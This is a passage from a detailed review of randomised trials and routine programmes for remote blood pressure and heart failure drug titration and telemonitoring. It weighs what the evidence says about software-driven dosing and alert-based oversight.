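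Side effects were reassuring overall. The extra leg swelling in TASMINH2 would be expected if more patients took amlodipine or similar drugs. In TASMINH4, 22% of the telemonitoring group reported dizziness, against 18% in usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. Cardiovascular events affected nine patients in usual care, 12 who posted their readings and 11 who used telemonitoring. With so few events, the trial can rule out a very large increase in risk but not a moderate one. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group, more than TASMINH4 enrolled in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a serious harm from 1% to 2% of patients.

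Two older European trials used a rule that was wrong for home readings. Doctors in both adjusted drugs to a target of 140/90 without knowing whether the readings came from home or the clinic. Home readings usually run lower, so patients in the home groups reached the target sooner, received less treatment and had worse control than patients treated according to clinic readings. McManus and colleagues attribute the better result in their own trial to a home target that was 5 mm Hg lower. The doctors in the older trials followed their rule correctly, so software following the same rule would have made the same mistake.

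### When staff apply the rule

In some trials, people who were not doctors applied the protocol, which comes closer to what software would do. *The effectiveness of health coaching, home blood pressure monitoring, and home-titration* (Bennett, Laird and colleagues, 2009) describes a planned trial for low-income patients at a San Francisco clinic. Ten health coaches, eight of them with no formal clinical training, rang patients every week. If blood pressure was above goal, the patient was taking the tablets and no side effect needed investigation, the coach and patient could agree to move to the next dose in an algorithm. A study physician then entered the change in the record. The algorithm required potassium and creatinine tests two weeks after patients started certain drugs.

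This plan therefore required a check for missed tablets and side effects before every increase. Even so, Kao and colleagues report that titration at home brought no significant benefit after six months. They describe the comparison as usual care, but under the protocol the control patients had the same weekly coaching and a home monitor, and could make an appointment if they needed more treatment. The trial therefore tested whether the algorithm added anything to coaching, and found no clear sign that it did. Faster titration may add little for patients who already have weekly contact with someone and a doctor they can see.

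*Wireless Home Blood Pressure Monitoring System With Automatic Outcome-Based Feedback* (Bilger, Koong and colleagues, 2021) gave software a larger role in adjusting doses. At the start of the trial, in two Singapore clinics, a doctor chose one drug for each patient and wrote down the higher dose to use next. The choice was limited to two calcium channel blockers and two beta blockers, because these need no potassium tests. Every day the system averaged the patient's readings from the past 28 days, provided there were at least eight. If the average was 135/85 or higher (135/80 for patients with diabetes), it flagged the patient on a dashboard, and a research coordinator rang the patient and told them to take the higher dose.

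No doctor had to approve the increase at that moment, so of the hypertension designs this one comes closest to alert-only oversight. The researchers stopped the trial early, citing unforeseen events, after enrolling 42 of the 224 patients they needed, and published no results. *Personalized Antihypertensive Treatment Optimization With Smartphone‐Enabled Remote Precision Dosing of Amlodipine* (Collier, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a completed study of phone-based dosing with one of the same drugs, but the study had no randomised comparison group.

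The trials also used different thresholds for extreme readings. In HOME BP, a reading above 180/110 or a systolic pressure below 100 triggered an email to the practice and advice to ring the GP within three days, which would be much too long for a patient with chest pain. The Singapore system responded to systolic readings of 180 or more, or below 90, and could advise a visit to the emergency department.

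### Trials of AI dosing in hypertension

CURATE.AI fits a curve to a few of a patient's own doses and blood pressure readings, and recommends a dose from that curve rather than from a fixed plan. In Alexandra Hospital's Singapore trial of the system, registered as *AI for Anti-hypertensive Medication Titration*, the treating physician receives the recommendations and decides the dose. The trial plans to enrol 45 patients in three groups: usual care, telemonitoring, and telemonitoring with CURATE.AI. The registry entry lists the trial as still enrolling and gives no results.

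The trial mainly tests whether the approach is feasible, and it is too small to show much more. With 15 patients in each group and the spread of blood pressures that HOME BP assumed, the margin of error on a difference between groups would be about ±12 mm Hg. The patients are also unusually simple to treat, because they take at most one blood pressure drug and the trial excludes people with heart failure, established cardiovascular disease or reduced kidney function. A curve drawn from a few readings is also subject to the random variation described earlier.

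The other system with a randomised trial is optima4BP, which analyses home readings and the patient's record. According to the registry entry for Optima Integrated Health's *Tailored Drug Titration Using Artificial Intelligence*, physicians in one group received recommendations from the software every five to eight weeks "for consideration". The trial is complete, with 164 patients, but the entry has no results, so the trial cannot count in the system's favour. The company registered and then withdrew an earlier trial, *Tailored Drug Titration Through Artificial Intelligence*, which aimed to lower systolic pressure by over 6 mm Hg more than standard care. The withdrawal does not necessarily mean that the software failed, since trials often lose their funding or their site.

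Skalidis and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of 2024 and found no other AI system for adjusting blood pressure drugs that had been validated in a randomised trial. They mention one further trial under way, AI-SMART. A 2026 review, *The role of artificial intelligence in hypertension management*, still describes the data on AI support for choosing drugs and doses as limited. *Physician-led telemedical care enhances blood pressure control in hypertension*, a German pilot trial from 2026, reported that systolic pressure fell by 15 mm Hg, compared with 4 mm Hg in standard care, but doctors adjusted the drugs themselves in regular phone calls.

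Software did not change a prescription by itself in any of these hypertension trials. CURATE.AI and optima4BP both advise a physician, and advice has a poor record when nobody has to act on it. Skalidis and colleagues describe an older trial with 2,111 patients at 14 practices, in which a computer system prompted clinicians to follow the prescribing guideline. Prescribing in line with the guideline reached 7% with the prompts and 5% without them, and blood pressure control did not differ. If optima4BP had no effect in a trial, it would be hard to know whether its recommendations were poor or physicians ignored them, unless the trial reported how often physicians accepted each recommendation and what happened to the patients when they did not.

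### Rapid titration in heart failure

In heart failure, the strongest evidence for titrating drugs on a schedule comes from STRONG-HF, which Mebazaa and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2022. It enrolled 1,078 patients hospitalised with acute heart failure who were not yet on full doses of their drugs. In the high-intensity group, clinicians raised doses to half the target before discharge and aimed for the full target two weeks later. They examined patients and tested their blood one, two, three and six weeks after discharge or a dose change.

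Under the protocol, clinicians did not raise doses if systolic pressure was below 95 mm Hg, heart rate was below 55 beats a minute or potassium was above 5.0 mmol/L. They also measured NT-proBNP, a substance that a strained heart releases into the blood. If its level was more than 10% higher than before discharge, they did not raise the beta blocker dose and considered increasing the diuretic.

Within 180 days, 15.2% of the high-intensity group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% in usual care. Most of the difference came from fewer readmissions. The trial's safety board recommended stopping early because the benefit was already clear, but early stopping tends to exaggerate an effect. Adverse events were more common with rapid titration (41% against 29% by 90 days), but serious ones were about equally frequent.

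Much of the STRONG-HF protocol could be written as software because its numerical limits are explicit and its order of checks is fixed. But patients in the high-intensity group had about five visits in three months, compared with one in usual care, and a clinician examined them for excess fluid each time. The trial supports the protocol as a whole and cannot separate the benefit of the dosing rules from that of the examinations. A home system would have to replace those examinations with questions and weight measurements.

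*Impact of Remote Titration Combined With Telemonitoring* (Artanian, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports the Medly pilot in Toronto, which randomised 42 patients at a specialist heart function clinic, half to have their drugs adjusted by telephone and half at clinic visits. Staff rang the telephone group every two weeks and changed their drugs using home weights, blood pressures, heart rates and symptoms, with blood tests at a local laboratory when needed. Within six months, 86% of the telephone group had finished titration, compared with 48% of the clinic group.

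The patients counted as "finished" included those who had reached the highest dose they could tolerate. Only 57% of the remote group and 29% of the clinic group reached target doses of three drug classes. The paper reports a p-value of 0.003 for this difference, but a standard chi-squared test comparing 12 of 21 patients with 6 of 21 gives about 0.06, which is much weaker evidence. Also, 43% of the clinic patients began the trial on a target dose of a beta blocker, compared with 24% of the remote patients.

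Patients in both groups used Medly, which applied written rules to their readings, sent them automated instructions and alerted clinicians if they got worse. The difference was that the remote group had more contact, with 20 visits and 99 calls in total, compared with 44 visits in the other group. That fits the estimate that full titration takes about ten small steps. A clinic that doesn't have time for ten appointments can sometimes find time for ten calls. People made the calls in this trial, though software might be able to make them.

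Faster titration also meant more side effects. In the remote group, 62% of patients had an adverse event that delayed titration, forced a change in treatment or led to an unplanned visit, compared with 48% in the clinic group. Low blood pressure and dizziness made up more than half of the 38 events, and six were high potassium. None was serious, but the 42 patients, whose average age was 55, were too few and too young for the trial to reveal much about rare harms in typical heart failure.

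Attempts to automate more of the process have had mixed results. Artanian and colleagues describe a trial of carvedilol, a beta blocker, in which an automated telemedicine system helped patients reach their final dose in 34 days instead of 64 but did not increase the number who reached the target dose. CardioCoach, a later feasibility trial, added decision support for titration. The trial had many technical problems, and the share of patients on target doses differed little from usual care (50% against 40% for beta blockers and 42% against 40% for ACE inhibitors).

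### Self-adjustment guided by left atrial pressure

A sensor in the left atrium, the chamber that fills the left ventricle, is the closest heart failure research has come to an insulin pump. It tracks the ventricle's filling pressure more directly than a sensor in the pulmonary artery can. A cardiologist places it by passing a catheter through the wall between the two atria.

In the HOMEOSTASIS study (Ritzema and colleagues, 2010), 40 patients with severe heart failure had the sensor implanted. Patients read the pressure twice a day with a handheld device. The physician had already entered a plan that matched pressure ranges to doses of diuretics and of drugs that widen the blood vessels. Such a plan might prescribe the usual 40 mg of furosemide when pressure is in the target range, an extra tablet when it is above the range, and none when it is well below. The device displayed the instruction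 for each reading, and the patient took the dose without a clinician approving it that day.

For the first three months, neither patients nor clinicians saw the readings, so this period served as a baseline. Average left atrial pressure fell from 17.6 to 14.8 mm Hg once the readings guided treatment. The rate of death or acute decompensation was 84% lower than in the first three months, although the data were compatible with a reduction of 32% to 96%. Average diuretic doses fell, while doses of ACE inhibitors or ARBs and of beta blockers rose.

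The study was not randomised, however. Patients usually receive an implant when they are at their worst, and many would have had fewer crises afterwards even without it. Those who died early also contributed no data to the later period.

The randomised test was LAPTOP-HF, whose investigators planned to enrol 730 patients but stopped at 486 because of complications from the implant procedure. The trial missed its main effectiveness goal. A further analysis, which counted hospital admissions as an earlier pulmonary artery trial had, found 41% fewer admissions for heart failure in the sensor group. This is weak evidence because the analysis was chosen after the main one had failed. The investigators reported the results mainly at a conference in 2016.

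The trial stopped because of the implantation procedure, not the dosing rule, so it did not settle whether automatic instructions based on a filling pressure work. A pulmonary artery sensor is easier to implant and could provide the pressure readings for the same kind of plan.

### What carries over to software

The hypertension trials support a narrow use of software fairly well: a clinician chooses the drug, the next dose and the target for each patient, and the software applies a rule for when to make the change. Patients in TASMINH2 and TASMIN-SR applied such rules after a few hours of training, and software could count high readings at least as reliably. It could also add the blood test and the questions about painkillers that the TASMINH2 plan left out. STRONG-HF supports extending this approach to heart failure, provided that a person or software does the safety checks on time.

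The GPs who chose the plans in these trials knew their patients and could leave out a drug that had caused a cough or interacted with another medicine. No randomised trial has compared plans written by software with plans written by clinicians. The two trials that used the wrong home blood pressure target show that one wrong number in a rule can leave a whole group of patients undertreated, even when doctors are responsible for every prescription.

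Software can also fail in ways that a paper plan cannot. It can attach one patient's readings to another or miss a week of data without anyone noticing. A patient who misreads a paper plan harms only herself, but software can repeat the same error for thousands of people before a clinician sees the pattern. Researchers noticed the technical problems in CardioCoach because they were watching a small group closely.

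The patients in the trials were also easier to treat than those in ordinary practice. TASMINH2 excluded people who were already taking more than two blood pressure drugs, whose systolic pressure fell by more than 20 mm Hg on standing, or who had dementia. HOME BP excluded people with atrial fibrillation, advanced kidney disease or a cardiovascular event in the previous three months. The heart failure trials excluded patients with very poor kidney function or high potassium. These exclusions were sensible, but they removed many of the people whom a wrong dose would harm most.

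HOME BP sent 11,399 invitations, and 12% of recipients responded positively and went on to screening. Those who gave reasons for declining were 73 years old on average, and 41% of them said they had no internet access. Hypertension is most common at that age, so a service based on these trials would have little evidence about many of its most likely patients.

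## Randomised trials of remote monitoring in heart failure

Patients with heart failure can decompensate between appointments, and clinicians use telemonitoring to catch this early. The patient sends in weight, symptoms or other readings, someone notices a change, and a clinician treats it before the patient needs to be admitted to hospital. Alert-only oversight depends on the same sequence, so the randomised trials of telemonitoring are the nearest available test of such oversight. In all of these trials, people chose the treatment, while software collected the readings and sometimes flagged or ranked patients.

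*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera et al., 2010) cites a Cochrane review in which telemonitoring reduced deaths by 44% and heart failure admissions by 21%, but many of the early studies pooled in the review were small, and their quality varied. Most later, larger trials found no benefit.

### Three large trials without a benefit

Chaudhry and colleagues ran the Tele-HF trial at 33 US cardiology practices. They enrolled 1,653 patients within 30 days of a hospital stay for heart failure and asked 826 of them to ring an automated line every day. These patients used the telephone keypad to answer recorded questions about symptoms and weight, and certain answers raised a flag. A coordinator at the practice checked the results every weekday except holidays. The practice had to contact each flagged patient and document its response, which could be a drug change, dietary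 advice or an appointment.

Within 180 days, 52.3% of the telemonitoring group had died or returned to hospital, compared with 51.5% in usual care. Ninety-two patients died with telemonitoring and 94 with usual care. The trial was large enough to make a reduction of more than about four percentage points in death or return to hospital unlikely.

One in seven patients assigned to telemonitoring never rang the system. Among those who did, the share ringing at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% in the last, which was about 47% of everyone assigned to telemonitoring. The system still raised 29,163 flags, with a median of 21 per patient. Chaudhry and colleagues say that cardiologists made deliberate decisions about the flags, but the practices did not record those decisions systematically, so nobody can tell how many flags led to a new dose, or how fast.

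Tele-HF was partly a test of automation. In an earlier, smaller trial by the same group, readmissions fell sharply when one skilled nurse supported patients. The researchers doubted that this approach would spread, because it relied on one unusually motivated person, so they tried an automated telephone line that reported to the patient's own clinicians. The automated line did not give a similar benefit. The researchers also worried that patients would delay seeking help because they assumed someone was watching their data. Practices reported no such cases, but staff had told patients to ring their clinicians directly about anything urgent.

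The BEAT-HF trial, reported in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016), enrolled more than 1,400 patients in hospital with heart failure. According to its protocol, *A remote monitoring and telephone nurse coaching intervention to reduce readmissions*, a study nurse taught patients before discharge, nurses coached them by telephone afterwards, and home devices sent in their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms. If a reading passed a set threshold, a nurse called the patient to look for the cause (American Hospital Association, *Discharged heart failure patients report better quality of life with remote monitoring*). The study nurse was not part of the patient's usual care team, so a drug change would normally have had to go through the patient's own doctors.

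In one trial, 50.8% of the monitored patients and 49.2% of the others returned to hospital within 180 days, according to the review *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure*, though the monitored patients reported a better quality of life. Another review, *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*, puts adherence to the monitoring at only 51.7%. In a later analysis of the same trial, patients who sent in their weight more regularly did better, but this may be because people who are becoming seriously ill often stop weighing themselves.

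The German TIM-HF trial had a much stronger response team, with heart failure specialists and nurses available 24 hours a day at a telemedical centre (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024, *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*). It enrolled 710 stable patients with a weak left ventricle. Patients in the monitored group sent in their weight, blood pressure and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's rhythm). Adherence was good, and 81% of them completed at least 70% of the daily transfers.

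Over a median of 26 months, monitoring had no detectable effect on deaths (odds ratio 0.99), but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of death to 48% higher. Heart failure admissions were slightly less common with monitoring, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### TIM-HF2

In TIM-HF, the subgroup of patients without major depression who had recently been in hospital with worsening heart failure did better with monitoring. Subgroup findings from a neutral trial are often due to chance, so the team ran a second trial in similar patients. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

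Eligible patients had been in hospital with heart failure in the previous 12 months and still had symptoms during ordinary or light activity. The researchers excluded people with major depression and those on haemodialysis. Of 2,423 people screened, 852 declined and 1,571 entered the trial. The participants' average age was 70.

Each day, monitored patients sent in their weight, blood pressure, heart rate, ECG, oxygen saturation and a rating of their own health. Software called Fontane helped identify high-risk patients using these readings and a blood marker measured every three months. Four physicians and five nurses worked full time in the Berlin centre during the day, seven days a week. From 4 pm to 8 am, one physician was on call at the centre and another at home. Patients also had a mobile phone to call the centre in an emergency.

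The staff did far more than answer alerts:

| Activity over the whole trial, for 765 patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Readings received | 1,026,078 |
| Case reviews by physicians and nurses | 38,694 |
| Monthly structured telephone interviews | 9,189 |
| Calls to check important readings | 4,324 |
| Medication changes started by the centre | 3,546 |
| Telephone consultations between physician and patient | 1,535 |
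| Hospital admissions started by the centre | 70 |

The centre started about one medication change for every 11 case reviews, or every 289 readings. Of the patients, 97% sent data on at least 70% of days, and staff contacted anyone with missing data within 24 hours.

The main outcome was days lost to unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays or death. Monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year, compared with 24.2 in usual care (p = 0.046). The researchers estimated that monitoring five patients for a year would give them, in total, one extra month alive and out of hospital. Deaths accounted for most of the difference, with 61 among monitored patients and 89 in usual care, a 30% lower death rate. Total days in hospital for unplanned cardiovascular reasons did not differ clearly between the groups, although monitored patients spent fewer days in hospital for heart failure (3.8 a year,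 compared with 5.6). Quality of life did not differ.

The reduction in deaths is less certain than the main analysis suggests. In the monitored group, 37 patients left the trial early, compared with 15 in usual care, and the main analysis included their deaths only until shortly after they left. When the researchers counted every death up to day 393, the reduction shrank to 26% and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.063). Comparing the death counts in the trial's two main reports suggests that about 12 of the 37 had died within two years of joining, compared with about two of the 15, so the patients who gave up monitoring were evidently a sick group. The analysis also left out 25 people assigned to monitoring who never started it. Because the main result was only just significant (p = 0.046), these omissions could have affected whether it reached significance.

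Unreported admissions would also have biased the results against monitoring if the researchers had not checked with health insurers. They found 262 admissions that nobody had reported, 248 of them in the usual care group. Staff in daily contact with patients hear about hospital stays that doctors who see patients every three months may miss. A trial without that check could miss a real benefit. Tele-HF was less exposed to this bias because its staff searched medical records and interviewed both groups.

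Monitoring stopped after a year, and the researchers followed the remaining 1,344 patients for another 12 months. Koehler and colleagues' *Mortality and morbidity 1 year after stopping a remote patient management intervention* reports that formerly monitored patients lost 21.7 days in that second year, compared with 24.2 in the other group, a difference easily explained by chance (ratio 0.97, p = 0.82). The monitored patients had scored better on a self-care questionnaire when monitoring stopped, but this made no clear difference to their later health. One reading is that monitoring works only while it continues. However, the second year was an imperfect test, because monitoring may have kept some very sick patients alive long enough to enter it.

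### Alerts from implanted defibrillators

Some patients with heart failure already have an implanted defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms. The device can also send data without the patient doing anything, which removes the adherence problem seen in Tele-HF.

OptiLink HF used defibrillators that measure electrical resistance across the chest. Fluid conducts electricity well, so a fall in resistance can mean that fluid is collecting in the lungs. The trial enrolled 1,002 patients at 65 German centres and switched on alerts for fluid build-up in half of them. After an alert, a physician was supposed to telephone the patient within two working days and follow a set plan, but could decide what treatment to give, if any. The alerts did not reduce deaths or cardiovascular admissions.

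Spethmann and colleagues report that 24% of the alarms never reached the physician and that the response was inappropriate in 40% of cases, because nobody contacted the patient, the contact came too late or the patient did not get suitable treatment. If the 40% refers to alarms that arrived, fewer than half of all alarms led to the planned response. A later analysis suggested that patients did better when physicians handled their alerts properly. Clinics that answer alerts on time may also provide better care in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that proper handling improved outcomes.

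IN-TIME used a different signal and had a better result. Its 664 patients had implants that reported heart rhythm and device function every day. Abnormal data went to the study centres, where nurses interviewed the patient and discussed treatment with physicians. On a combined score, 18.9% of the monitored patients worsened, compared with 27.2% of the others, and 3.0% died (about 10 patients), compared with 8.2% (about 27). Heart failure admissions did not differ, which would be surprising if the benefit came from detecting fluid early. Earlier treatment of rhythm problems or faulty pacing, or chance, could explain the benefit.

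*Telemedicine in Cardiology* describes REM-HF as the largest trial of remote monitoring in heart failure. REM-HF used implanted devices, as IN-TIME did, and found no significant difference in outcomes. REM-HF staff reviewed the data weekly, whereas the IN-TIME devices reported daily.

### Pulmonary artery pressure sensors

Sensors implanted in the pulmonary artery measure pressure, a more direct sign of fluid build-up, and their trials have the most consistent results on admissions. In CHAMPION, 550 North American patients who had symptoms with light activity received a sensor, but physicians saw readings from only half of them, which they used to adjust drugs. That half had 39% fewer heart failure admissions than the other half. Because every patient had the implant, the procedure cannot explain the difference.

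When the randomised phase ended, physicians began to use the control group's readings too, and that group's heart failure admissions fell 48% from their earlier rate. This fits the main result but is weaker evidence because, as in HOMEOSTASIS, admissions might have fallen anyway.

GUIDE-HF extended the method to 1,000 US patients, some with milder symptoms. Its main result was not statistically significant, and the benefit that Spethmann and colleagues cite comes from an analysis limited to the months before the COVID-19 pandemic. MONITOR-HF, with 348 Dutch patients, again found a sizeable reduction in admissions. Its control patients had no sensor, so patients and doctors knew who was in which group, and this can affect decisions about sending someone to hospital.

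### Testing the explanation of rapid response

| Trial | Data | Who responded | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | Weight and symptoms | The patient's cardiology practice, on weekdays | No difference |
| BEAT-HF | Weight, blood pressure, heart rate, symptoms | Nurses, by telephone | No difference in readmissions |
| TIM-HF | Weight, blood pressure, ECG | Physicians and nurses, day and night | No difference in deaths |
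| TIM-HF2 | As TIM-HF, plus oxygen saturation, self-rated health and a blood marker | Physicians and nurses, day and night | Fewer days lost; fewer deaths |
| OptiLink HF | Fluid alert from a defibrillator | Physician, within two working days | No difference |
| IN-TIME | Daily rhythm and device data | Nurses and physicians at study centres | Fewer patients worsened; fewer deaths |
| CHAMPION | Pulmonary artery pressure | Physicians | Fewer heart failure admissions |

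A common explanation for this pattern is that monitoring works only when each alert leads quickly to a change in treatment. This fits OptiLink HF, where many alerts led to no action, and BEAT-HF, where a nurse's call was only the first step towards a new prescription. It also fits a French comparison, *Benefits of Interventional Telemonitoring on Survival and Unplanned Hospitalization* (Galinier, Itier and colleagues, 2022), in which all patients recorded weight and symptoms in the same way but staff managed the alerts differently in each group. The paper reported benefits from the more specialised response, but it drew on both a trial and a routine programme, so the comparison was not randomised.

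TIM-HF is the main evidence against this explanation. Physicians were on duty day and night and patients were well motivated, but monitoring did not reduce deaths. Tele-HF also counts against it, because practices had to act on every flag, although flags raised at the weekend may have waited until Monday.

Another doubt is whether treatment changes explain the lower mortality in TIM-HF2. Koehler and colleagues credit much of the benefit to titration of the recommended drugs and to timely diuretic changes. The published figures do not confirm this. At the end of the monitored year, the two groups had nearly the same drug use by class: 91% and 90% took a beta blocker, and 51% and 50% took a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist. Doses may still have differed, and a brief increase in a diuretic earlier in the year would not appear in these figures.

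Patient selection explains the contrast between TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 more simply, because the second trial kept the round-the-clock centre and mainly changed who could enter. But patient selection cannot fully explain the results either, because everyone in Tele-HF and BEAT-HF had just been in hospital with heart failure, and monitoring did not help them. Monitoring may work only when patients are at high risk and a team can act at once. TIM-HF2 met both conditions, whereas TIM-HF lacked the high-risk patients and Tele-HF lacked the team. This explanation fits the three trials well, but it was easy to construct after seeing their results.

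Better signals probably help reduce admissions. In CHAMPION, both groups had the same implant, but physicians could use the pressure readings in only one group. Weight is a weak guide to filling pressure, so a team that relies on it will miss some patients and telephone others unnecessarily. But even a good signal helps only if someone acts on it. TIM-HF2 succeeded with mostly ordinary home measurements, while OptiLink HF failed with a sensor designed to detect fluid.

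Contact with staff may help even without devices. The German INH trial enrolled 715 patients after a hospital stay. Nurses telephoned 352 of them and received their measurements only through those calls. The other 363 had usual care. The combined rate of death and readmission did not differ between the groups, but fewer of the telephoned patients died. DIAL, a trial of telephone support in 1,518 outpatients, reduced heart failure admissions, according to *The role of non-invasive devices for the telemonitoring of heart failure patients*. The TIM-HF2 staff also rang every patient once a month, whatever their readings. However, BEAT-HF included regular coaching calls and did not reduce readmissions.

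Chance remains a serious possibility. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a systematic review from 2025, covers 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients and finds inconsistent effects on deaths and a trend towards no effect on readmissions. If none of 32 independent trials had tested anything useful, the probability that at least one would still show a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome is:

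1 − 0.975³² ≈ 0.56

The formula uses 0.975 because only half of the usual 5% error rate applies to false findings of benefit. TIM-HF2 is more credible than a trial picked at random from that group, since its researchers named the patients who should benefit before they began. But it still needs repeating, because it reached p = 0.046 and its result on deaths lost significance after a fuller count. Koehler and colleagues argue instead for long studies in ordinary care, because they think new randomised trials would only confirm the basic idea. Such studies are much less able than randomised trials to rule out chance or differences between patients. For example, *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure*, a German study from 2025, found no reduction in deaths over 33 months, but its researchers suspect that the monitored patients were sicker from the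 start.

On this evidence, many alerts seem useful only if they get a fast response, but a fast response does not guarantee a benefit. The trials differ in too many ways to show how much each component contributes. The German PASSPORT-HF trial should separate the effect of a pressure sensor from that of telephone support. All 554 planned patients are to receive structured telephone support from heart failure nurses, but only half are to receive the sensor, so any difference between the groups should come from the sensor and the treatment it prompts. The trial's first results were due in 2026.

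### The physicians in the best positive trial

TIM-HF2 produced the best result for monitoring without an implant, using a service with physicians on duty at all hours. It therefore supports responsive care by a specialist team, but does not by itself support replacing those physicians with software. Fontane helped the staff decide which patients to look at first, and the staff then decided whether to ring the patient, change a drug or arrange a hospital bed. The Sentinel study, covered with the other tests on stored records, claims to automate this model of care.

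The centre's staff also did much more than respond to alerts. They reviewed each patient's case about 50 times on average and interviewed patients every month, including those whose readings were fine. Some of the benefit may have come from what they learned in those calls, such as that a patient had stopped taking her tablets or was sleeping upright in a chair. A system that contacts a clinician only when a reading crosses a threshold would remove most of these conversations, and TIM-HF2 did not test remote monitoring without them.

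The trial also does not show that every part of the service was necessary. Home readings arrived once a day at a fixed time, so the physicians on night duty may have dealt mainly with patients who rang in. If so, software could take over much of the daytime sorting while a human still answered the emergency line. The published results do not separate the effect of night cover from that of the rest of the service. In its summary of the trial, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research expects the physician and nurse input to make the service costly. That gives health systems a reason to automate parts of it, but doing so changes the treatment that the trial tested.

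## Results from remote-care programmes in routine use

From 2017, two programmes at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, adjusted patients' drugs remotely as part of ordinary care. In both, software applied written rules, staff without a clinical licence spoke to the patients, and pharmacists signed the prescriptions. Both are examples of prior approval by a pharmacist rather than a doctor.

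### The hypertension programme

*A remote hypertension management program clinical algorithm* (Nichols, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) gives the programme's rules in full. Each patient takes 28 blood pressure readings over a week, or at least 12, using a cuff that transmits them to software, which averages them. A navigator, who has no clinical licence, teaches the patient to use the cuff and passes on instructions. A pharmacist reviews the average and any blood tests, then writes the prescription. State law allows pharmacists to do this under a collaborative drug therapy management agreement, a standing agreement with prescribing rules designed with physicians.

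The 58-year-old on 10 mg of lisinopril has an average of 137/84, which is above the programme's home target of 130/80, so her next step would be a higher dose. If her last potassium result was 4.6 mmol/L, the software would warn the pharmacist even though this is normal, because its threshold for this type of drug is 4.5. The pharmacist would either acknowledge the warning and go ahead, or change the plan and document it. After at least a week on the new dose, she would measure her blood pressure for another week.

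This is much faster than TASMINH2, which required two months of high readings, but needless increases in treatment are more likely. With the variation that Rose and colleagues estimated, a patient whose true systolic pressure is 125 has about a one-in-six chance of averaging 130 or more in the week used to decide her treatment.

Physicians become involved at set points. The pharmacist consults the physician in charge if, for example, a patient's diastolic pressure is above target but systolic pressure is already below 105. Patients still above target on full doses of three drugs have blood tests for an underlying cause. Those with such a cause, or with no drug options left, are referred to a hypertension specialist. Each day, the software also lists patients with dangerous readings, such as a systolic pressure of 200 or more, or 90 or less. A pharmacist or nurse practitioner phones them to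 ask about symptoms, measuring technique and missed tablets.

*Development of an entirely remote, non‐physician led hypertension management program* (Fisher, Fera and colleagues, 2019) reports a pilot with 130 patients in which a nurse practitioner and pharmacists made the drug changes. Home pressure fell below the target of 135/85 mm Hg in 105 patients, 11 dropped out, and three with resistant hypertension went to a specialist. Average systolic pressure fell from 155 to 124 mm Hg in those who reached the target, but the first figure was measured in the clinic and the second at home, where pressure is usually lower. In the 99 patients who had a later clinic reading, average systolic pressure in the clinic fell from 157 to 139 mm Hg, a drop of 18 rather than 31.

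The full programme enrolled 3,658 patients with hypertension between January 2018 and July 2021, alongside a similar service for cholesterol. According to *Results of a Remotely Delivered Hypertension and Lipid Program in More Than 10 000 Patients* (2023), patients who took part in drug management had a clinic systolic pressure 8.7 mm Hg lower after six months and 9.7 mm Hg lower after 12 months. The comparison group was drawn from 1,266 people across both services who wanted advice but no drug changes. Systolic pressure in this group was 1.5 mm Hg lower after six months and 0.2 mm Hg higher after 12 months.

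Many patients left the programme before reaching their target. Brigham Health reports that by December 2021, 41% of the hypertension patients had reached their target and 14% were still in active treatment. Another 37% had become unreachable (29%) or dropped out (8%), and the remaining 8% had gone back to their primary care physician because of missed treatment or problems with communication. Brigham Health does not report how many patients staff referred to a physician for medical reasons, the figure that would help most in judging how much of the work could be done without one. The three referrals in the pilot cover only resistant hypertension.

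The programme also required a lot of contact with patients. Healio's *Remote, algorithm-driven program improves hypertension, LDL in high-risk patients* (2021) reports that staff made 100,663 calls and wrote 27,885 prescriptions across the two services, or about nine calls and 2.6 prescriptions per patient. In HCPLive's *Remote Hypertension Program Supported Blood Pressure Control During COVID-19*, the median time to reach maintenance fell from 19.6 weeks before the pandemic to 11.8 weeks during it, while calls rose from 3.1 to 8.2 a month. The extra calls may have helped patients reach maintenance sooner, but patients also took more readings in that period, and the team favoured drugs that need no blood tests.

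### The heart failure programme

At Brigham and Women's Hospital, part of the same group, software had a larger role in choosing the drug. *Rationale and design of a navigator‐driven remote optimization of guideline‐directed medical therapy* (Blood, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) describes an application that generated the next drug change from each patient's data, including blood pressure, heart rate, potassium and kidney function. The pharmacist passed the change to a navigator, who rang the patient and reported back on symptoms and readings. The pharmacist then signed the prescription, with a nurse practitioner and a heart failure cardiologist supervising.

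The hospital found 1,028 eligible patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Only 197 joined, and the other 831, who declined or whose clinicians did, served as the comparison group. Desai, Maclean and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Optimization of Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy*, report the results for the remote group, and Healio's *Remote titration of HF medications may increase utilization* (2019) gives those for usual care:

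| Share of patients taking each drug class | Remote programme, start to 3 months | Usual care, start to 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor, ARB or ARNi | 70.1% to 86.3% | 72.6% to 74.4% |
| Beta blocker | 77.2% to 91.9% | 84.5% to 86.3% |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist | 25.9% to 30.5% | 28.9% to 30.3% |

Doses also rose in the remote group, but treatment with mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, the class with the greatest risk of high potassium, hardly changed. The rules added drugs in sequence, so three months may have been too short to show a change, but caution about potassium could also explain the result.

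Navigators made 794 drug changes, averaging 8.6 calls and about four hours on the phone per patient, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Remote, Navigator-Directed Care Improves Medication Use Among Heart Failure Patients* (2020). That is about one hour on the phone per change. Software had already worked out the next dose, so automating that step further would save little of this time.

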